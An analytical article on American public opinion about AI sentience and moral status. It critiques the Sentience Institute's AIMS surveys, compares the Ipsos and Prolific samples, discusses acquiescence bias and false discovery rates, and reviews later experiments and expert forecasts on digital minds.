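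Pauketat and colleagues wondered whether fear of AI reduces concern for it. In the supplement, people who saw AI as more dangerous tended to care less about how AIs are treated, though this is only a correlation. If one caused the other, it would be awkward for the institute, whose chair has argued that safety and AI welfare should be pursued together. In 2021, however, Pauketat and colleagues had found no correlation between caution about developing sentient AI and moral consideration of it.

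The median forecast of five years until AI sentience excludes the 10% of respondents who said AI would never be sentient and counts the 20% who said it already was as answering "zero years". Among those who expected sentience in the future, the median was ten years.

The fall in the median from ten years to five is also uncertain, because the instructions changed. In 2021, people who thought that sentient AI already existed had to enter −1, and those who thought it would never exist had to enter 0. The 2023 survey swapped these codes. Since zero is the natural answer for something that already exists, some people may have entered it by mistake in 2021. The researchers would then have treated them as saying "never" and left them out, making the 2021 median too long. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) disclosed the change in a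 footnote and called the fall non-significant, but the 2024 paper called it significant.

### Two figures for one ban

The most quoted AIMS result, that 69% of Americans support a ban on sentient AI, comes from the supplement, where the exact figure was 69.5%. In the earlier 2023 main wave, 61.5% agreed with the same statement, "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs".

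Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points between samples of this size. The supplement included many more questions about extinction and loss of control, which may have made respondents warier. Support for banning "AI-enhanced humans" and "robot-human hybrids" was also about five points higher in the supplement. Anthis and colleagues list the different context, the later date and random variation as possible reasons. The main waves are better for comparisons over time, and they show a rise from 57.7% to 61.5%, which narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance.

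The source of the ban figure matters most when people combine it with other results. *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary the researchers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the 69% who support a ban alongside the 71% who think sentient AIs deserve respect, though the two figures come from different people. In the main wave, 71.1% wanted respect for sentient AIs and 61.5% wanted to ban their development. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 32.6% must hold both views, since the figures add up to 132.6%. This minimum would be lower if many people had an opinion on only one of the questions.

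The two views are consistent. Someone who thinks a being capable of suffering deserves respect may not want anyone to create one until people know how to treat it well. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that might create artificial suffering, and his proposal partly inspired the survey question. Other supporters may simply fear sentient machines. The survey included no question about people's reasons, so it can't show how many had AI welfare in mind.

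### How much changed after ChatGPT?

In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 results from the two main waves and found that nine had changed significantly. They concluded that opinion was largely stable.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if the probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large (the p-value) is below 5%. Nine of the 93 comparisons were still significant after Pauketat and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, nine would not be impressive, because 93 comparisons would produce about five significant differences by chance (93 × 0.05 = 4.65) even if nobody's opinion had changed.

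They controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. The standard method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and, with 93 tests and a rate of 5%, sets the limit for the result ranked k at k × 0.05 / 93. For nine results to count as significant, the ninth smallest p-value must be below about 0.005. On average, fewer than one of the nine would be a false positive. The nine results may not reflect nine separate shifts in opinion, because the 93 comparisons included both individual questions and averages of those questions.

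Anthis and colleagues found many more changes in the same data, including significant rises for all four mental faculties, all three threat questions and concern for ten of the 11 kinds of AI. They allowed a false discovery rate of 10%, but that may not fully explain the difference. The rating for "having feelings" rose by 2.8 points, and the standard errors in their paper imply a standard error of about 1.3 for that rise (√(0.870² + 0.919²)). A simple comparison then gives a p-value of about 0.03, while the paper gives one below 0.001. Their regression may have handled the weights differently. The rise in "having feelings" is better treated as tentative, but the rise in "thinking analytically" is convincing by either method because it is about four standard errors.

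The rise in support for the ban had a p-value of 0.046, which would count as significant in a single test. Correcting for multiple tests raised the value to 0.1005, just over the paper's cutoff of 0.1. The evidence for a rise is weak, and it would be practically as weak if the value had fallen just under the cutoff.

### Testing the wording

The supplement repeated ten statements from the main survey without the word "sentient". Agreement was lower for all ten, though the gap varied widely.

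| Statement | All AIs (supplement) | Sentient AIs (main wave) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging them physically without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% |
| They deserve to be treated with respect | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| I support granting them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% |
| I support campaigns against exploiting them | 53.0% | 55.8% |

Both the wording of the statements and their context differed between the surveys. The main wave presented the statements among moral questions, while the supplement surrounded them with questions about risk. The simplest explanation for the gap is that people care whether an AI can feel, as the institute's arguments suggest they should, but context may account for some of it. Responses on the ban on sentient AI differed by eight points between the two surveys despite identical wording. Context does not affect every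 question, however, as the statement about the importance of AI welfare, which never included "sentient", drew 30.3% agreement in 2021 and 29.8% in the supplement. A cleaner test would randomly assign the two wordings within one survey.

Most respondents (60.7%) thought it wrong to torture AIs in general, even though most did not believe that any existing AI was sentient. Some may have been thinking of future AIs, which the definition included, and others were probably reacting to the word "torture".

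The supplement also asked twice about a six-month pause on some AI development, which an open letter had called for in March 2023. Support was 69.1% in the version that cited the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and 65.9% in the version that cited critics who expected enormous social and economic benefits from AI research. The small difference suggests that support did not depend on which argument people read. The paper calls the second version reversed, but both versions asked whether people would support or oppose a pause, so the result does little to rule out a habit of giving favourable answers.

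A pair of opposite statements in the supplement provided a better check for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. 71.0% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 36.7% agreed with the same statement with "I oppose" in place of "I support". If people had answered consistently, only 29.0% would have agreed with the second statement. Counting the 63.3% who rejected it as supporters and averaging that figure with the 71.0% gives support of about 67%. Acquiescence therefore inflated the result by a few points but does not explain the majority support.

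The question about banning sentient AI had no such reversed version in these surveys. People had also probably thought much less about sentient AI than about regulation, so acquiescence could have a larger effect on their answers about the ban. The question also didn't mention the possible downsides of a ban, and support for banning slaughterhouses had fallen sharply once researchers reminded people that it would mean giving up meat.

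### The researchers' replies and their advice

Pauketat and colleagues raised several of these doubts in their 2021 report. They accepted that a survey entirely about AI, or loaded words such as "torture", might encourage people to agree with statements or give answers that sound virtuous. They replied that respondents had also given less generous answers, since most saw AIs as threatening and thought they should be subservient to humans. This is a good reply to the worry about virtuous answers, but not to the worry about a tendency to agree, because people also gave the less generous answers by agreeing with statements.

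Another worry was that the questions made little sense to people who think AI can never be sentient. The researchers had included the "no opinion" option for these respondents. They also defended keeping the wording fixed, because fixed wording lets later surveys measure change even if the level of agreement in any one year is hard to interpret. Measuring change is the survey's main strength, since a question that exaggerates support by ten points can still detect a rise if it exaggerates by about the same amount each time.

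Anthis and colleagues added that they would hesitate to apply the results outside the United States. They also did not run an experiment to find out why people respond socially to AI.

They advised designers to expect people to react very differently to the same system, and to avoid presenting AIs as if all of them have minds or none ever could. People who see too much feeling in a companion chatbot may neglect their human relationships, and people who see too little may one day mistreat a system that can suffer. This advice is sensible and does not depend on the exact percentages.

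The policy advice relies more heavily on the survey answers. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* argued that advocates of AI safety could expect to be "relatively successful with strong proposals", much as Anthis had suggested to animal advocates after the slaughterhouse poll. The researchers were more cautious about bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. They hadn't defined either term, and supposed that people were picturing something from science fiction rather than a hearing aid that uses AI. The same caution applies to "sentient AI", because respondents were given a definition but most people think no such AI exists.

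## Later surveys and experiments, 2024 to 2026

In November and December 2024, the institute ran the third main wave of AIMS, this time with two samples. As in the earlier waves, it recruited American adults through Ipsos and its partner panels, 1,099 in all. It recruited another 1,510 through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research and where the institute had run many of its experiments. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis published the results in February 2026 in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*.

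In the Ipsos sample, the only one comparable with the earlier waves, 66% of people with an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 57.7% in 2021 and 61.5% in 2023. By a simple calculation, the rise since 2021 is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A steady tendency to agree with statements wouldn't explain it either. Pauketat and colleagues still advise caution about trends. The share who believed that sentient AI already exists hardly changed, from 18.8% in 2023 to 17%, even though chatbots had become much more common.

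Pauketat reported in January 2026 that the institute had run another wave in 2025, along with a supplement. As of early December 2026, the institute does not appear to have published results from either or announced a 2026 wave. The 2024 results took about 14 months to appear, so the delay is not unusual, but the newest AIMS figures describe opinion in 2024.

### Two samples, two answers

The Ipsos and Prolific samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. The table shows some of the differences.

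| Measure | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Sentient AI exists: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI exists: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AI exists: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: yes | 35% | 41% |
| AIs have mental faculties (average, 0 to 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Moral concern for AIs (average, 1 to 5) | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
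| Not religious | 22% | 36% |

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that Prolific cannot readily replace a nationally representative sample for this subject. They used its "Representative Sample" option, which matched the census on age and sex and came close on ethnicity. But its respondents were more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI than the Ipsos sample.

Those traits do not explain the gap in attitudes. The researchers used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which divides the difference between two averages into a part that measured traits predict and a remainder. The gap in moral concern was 0.43 points, and the measured traits accounted for 4.3% of it, or about 0.02 points. On the treatment of sentient AIs, Ipsos respondents scored 0.19 points higher than Prolific respondents, although their traits predicted a score about 0.23 points lower, partly because people with more exposure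 to AI tend to show more concern for it and Prolific users had more exposure. The unexplained gap was therefore about 0.42 points, more than twice the observed gap. Pauketat and colleagues infer that researchers could not fix Prolific data by adjusting for demographics.

An unexplained gap could also come from the Ipsos sample, whose respondents scored higher on all six of the survey's combined measures. They credited AIs with more mind, felt more concern for them, wanted better treatment for sentient ones and were more willing to campaign for them, but they also felt more threatened by AI and were more supportive of bans. It is odd for one sample to score higher on both concern and threat, because in the 2023 supplement people who saw AI as more dangerous tended to care less about how AIs are treated. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would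 produce this pattern by raising both scores.

Agreeing too readily would not directly affect the ratings of mind and moral concern, because those questions had no statement to agree with. Careless answering could raise those ratings, since random clicks average out at the middle of the scale (50 for mind and 3 for concern), and the Ipsos averages are closer to the middle than the Prolific ones. But random clicks would have lowered the Ipsos scores for threat and support for bans, which were above the middle. The rival explanation therefore works only if some respondents agreed too readily and others didn't pay attention.

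The answers about sentience are also evidence against plain yes-saying, because it should have made Ipsos respondents more likely to call sentient AI possible, and they were less likely to. Carelessness doesn't fit well either. Suppose both samples held the same views, but some Ipsos respondents chose at random between "yes", "no" and "not sure". About 27% of them would have to answer at random to raise belief that sentient AI exists from 11% to 17%. About 60% would have to do so to cut the "no" answers from 64% to 45%, which is hard to believe of people who had passed an attention check. More Ipsos respondents were probably just unsure, which is understandable because 48% of them reported no experience with AI.

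### How good are the panels?

Other research on data quality tends to favour Prolific. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison by Douglas and colleagues that found better data on Prolific than on other popular online sources. It also cites a test in which about 11 or 12% of Prolific participants chose an option that was plainly worse than another, no more than in a good physical laboratory. The institute's Pauketat had earlier praised Prolific's vetting of participants in a customer story published by the company (2023), saying she trusted the site to provide valid, high-quality data.

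Chatbots that fill in surveys are a newer worry. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a test of survey companies in which a detector flagged about 16% of 400 responses from one company as possibly completed by a chatbot. In an earlier trial, the detector had flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by humans. However, Prolific built the detector and paid for the study, which tested its competitors. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that few submissions on Prolific involved AI help, but that researchers routinely approved the ones that did. Neither study measured how many chatbots, if any, answered AIMS in 2024.

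Respondents who answer carefully can still differ from the general population. Prolific had about 102,000 active workers in the United States at the time of the 2026 study, all of them volunteers, like the members of the Ipsos panels. A probability panel avoids this problem at the start by inviting people at random. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) reports that such panels produce much better data than volunteer ones, partly because they keep out bots and fake respondents. But probability panels cost much more, and few of the people invited agree to join.

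Putting the AIMS questions to a probability panel would be the best way to settle the matter. If its answers resembled the Ipsos ones, the institute's reading would be right. A cheaper test would give a random half of each sample the statement "I oppose a ban" instead of "I support a ban". If acquiescence explains the gap, Ipsos respondents should agree more than Prolific users with both versions. If they actually favor a ban more, they should agree more with "I support a ban" and less with "I oppose a ban". Researchers could also add a few claims that no honest and attentive person would accept, such as having used an AI product that does not exist.

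The evidence so far favours a mixed explanation. Prolific users are not typical Americans, as the institute says, but the Ipsos figures could still be wrong. The nine-point gap on the ban is a better guide to the uncertainty than the three-point margin of error.

### Which AIs seem to have minds

Sampling matters less when researchers compare answers within a single sample. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Prolific participants to rate 14 AIs and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the 26, chosen at random. For each one they answered eight questions on a scale from 0 to 100, two for each of four qualities:

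- *Agency*: whether it can plan, work towards goals and control itself.
- *Experience*: whether it can feel pain and pleasure.
- *Moral agency*: how wrong it would be for it to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible.
- *Moral patiency*: how wrong it would be to harm it, and how much moral concern it deserves.

Participants attributed very little experience to the AIs. Average scores ranged from 4.9 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.9 for Jennie, a robotic puppy. ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from a rock's. Agency scores were higher, ranging from 21.9 for Jennie to 39.4 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero's score did not differ significantly from a human toddler's, probably because one of the two questions was about self-control.

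All 14 AIs scored lower than an ant on moral patiency, and most of the gaps were large (at least 0.8 standard deviations). Jennie scored highest of the AIs, at 35.9, compared with 11.7 for a rock and 95.4 for an adult human. Across the AIs, perceived experience predicted moral patiency more than twice as strongly as agency did, which fits the institute's view that people care about whether a being can feel. On moral agency, a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software scored 54.6, about the same as a chimpanzee. Ladak and colleagues worry that people may blame a machine when they should blame its makers. The score may exaggerate that risk, because people who say it would be very wrong for a car to harm someone may be thinking of how bad the crash would be.

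These ratings are far lower than those in AIMS, whose respondents in 2023 gave current AIs an average of 36.5 out of 100 for having feelings. The switch to Prolific can explain only a little of the difference, since Prolific users rated AI minds five points lower than the Ipsos sample did in 2024. Naming a particular product probably matters more, and so does asking about a rock and a chimpanzee in the same survey. People who have just rated a chimpanzee's capacity for pain may give a vacuum cleaner a lower rating than they otherwise would.

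### Telling people that an AI can feel

A second line of work uses experiments to test causes. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Prolific participants. All participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and looks up information. Some descriptions presented Corion as autonomous. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched on without help, stopped its calculations and chose to read about wind. Others presented Corion as sentient, and the breeze gave it intense pleasure. The control versions described Corion as lacking these abilities. Participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and answered questions about Corion and about AIs in general.

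The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256) only sentience. The third (741) and fourth (1,451) varied both, so people read about an AI with autonomy only, sentience only, both or neither. The table gives effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The figures for the fourth experiment are approximate, calculated from the paper's *F* statistics with the formula *d* ≈ 2√(*F*/*N*), where *N* is the number of participants.

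| Outcome | Autonomy, first experiment | Sentience, second experiment | Autonomy, fourth experiment | Sentience, fourth experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.71 | 1.96 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| AIs are harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.11 | no significant effect |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | no significant effect | 0.30 | no significant effect | no significant effect |

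Pauketat and colleagues combined 42 effects from the four experiments and found that sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 compared with 0.70). The average for sentience depends heavily on the questions about Corion's mind, where a large effect is expected because people who read that Corion feels intense pleasure will naturally say that it has feelings. The effects on views about how AIs in general should be treated were much smaller, and in the largest experiment they were nearly equal for sentience and autonomy. Concern was lowest when Corion had neither ability, and giving it both did not reliably raise concern above the level for one.

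The effects were small but informative, because reading a page about one imaginary assistant changed what people said about all AIs. The result is also better evidence than the institute's early correlations, because participants were randomly assigned to descriptions. But the descriptions stated Corion's sentience as a fact, while the sentience of any real AI would be disputed, and the effect could be weaker if people had to judge for themselves.

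The findings on fear were less consistent. Autonomy made AIs seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, one of the two early studies in Prolific's 2023 customer story. Sentience increased support for bans in that experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news about ChatGPT changed people's reactions, or that the third experiment's explicit labels for autonomy and sentience clashed with how people usually think of them.

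Support for bans may depend more on broad attitudes than on what a particular AI can do. According to Pauketat's summary, a 2025 paper by Bullock and colleagues found in AIMS data that people's perception of AI risks, and their trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems, predict their support for regulation. This held for soft measures, such as slowing AI development, and for strong ones, such as banning data centres or sentient AI. These correlations do not show that a change in trust would change anyone's position.

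In another 2025 paper, Manoli and colleagues surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion chatbot. These users had much more experience of AI than the average AIMS respondent. The researchers described "digital companionship" as a new kind of relationship, and found that the two groups differed in their attitudes to chatbots and to AI. Studying heavy users is a good way to learn how such relationships work, but it can't show how common they are.

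### Other polls and the experts

Outside polls and AIMS give very different figures for beliefs that sound similar. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports that most people think ChatGPT has some degree of consciousness, and TweakTown's *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'* gives the share as two-thirds of 300 people. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, only about 10% said ChatGPT was sentient. The Waterloo researchers used a graded scale and counted any answer above the lowest point as attributing some consciousness, while AIMS counted only people who answered "yes". Graded scales can pick up some attribution even for ordinary objects. In Ladak and colleagues' ratings, a plate averaged 3.6 out of 100 for experience, so at least a few people must have rated it above zero.

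A Verasight poll, *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), is even harder to compare. Verasight asked 1,000 US adults how far they agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings", and 68% agreed. Anyone who thinks dogs have feelings could agree, so the figure provides almost no information about views on robots. Verasight also did not include a reversed statement to check for acquiescence.

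YouGov (2025) avoided both problems by asking 3,516 adults about AI alone and offering degrees of likelihood rather than a statement to agree with. It asked how likely it is "that some artificial intelligence (AI) systems will eventually develop consciousness". None of the six answers drew more than 28% of respondents. Because "eventually" has no time limit, the results cannot be compared with the AIMS figure for belief in sentient AI today.

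The use of "robots/AIs" in AIMS questions poses a difficulty because what people imagine when they read the term can change, even though the institute keeps the wording fixed. Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) found that only about one in ten adults think first of robots or science fiction when they hear "AI". People's first associations were probably different in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

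Forecasts vary just as much. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median guess was that AI would be sentient in five years. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). In both groups, the median estimate was an even chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. The difference in terms can't explain the gap. A sentient being must have subjective experience, so AI with subjective experience should arrive no later than sentient AI. A likelier cause is that the institute's median leaves out people who answered "never". Asking for a single guess may also lead people to give earlier dates than asking for probabilities.

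Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, put similar questions to 67 people with relevant expertise in February and March 2025. Saad had earlier worked for the Sentience Institute. Their definition of a digital mind was narrower than the institute's. It had to be capable of subjective experience, and the forecasts covered only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median probabilities were 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will create one at some point. By date, they were:

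| Year | Median probability that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The 4.5% is a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the share of Ipsos respondents, 17%, who said that sentient AI already exists. If every American thought there was a 17% chance that some AI is sentient, hardly anyone would answer "yes". Caviola and Saad warn that their group probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Eighteen of the 67 were digital minds researchers, and people who think digital minds are impossible rarely enter that field. It is somewhat reassuring that the group agreed with the larger sample of AI researchers about 2050, although Caviola worked on both surveys.

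The experts were less enthusiastic than the public about stopping the technology. Their views of a moratorium lasting until 2040 were mixed, but slightly favourable on balance. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that a delay would only mean creating the first digital minds later, when more was at stake. The two results are not directly comparable, because the AIMS question was about a global ban with no end date.
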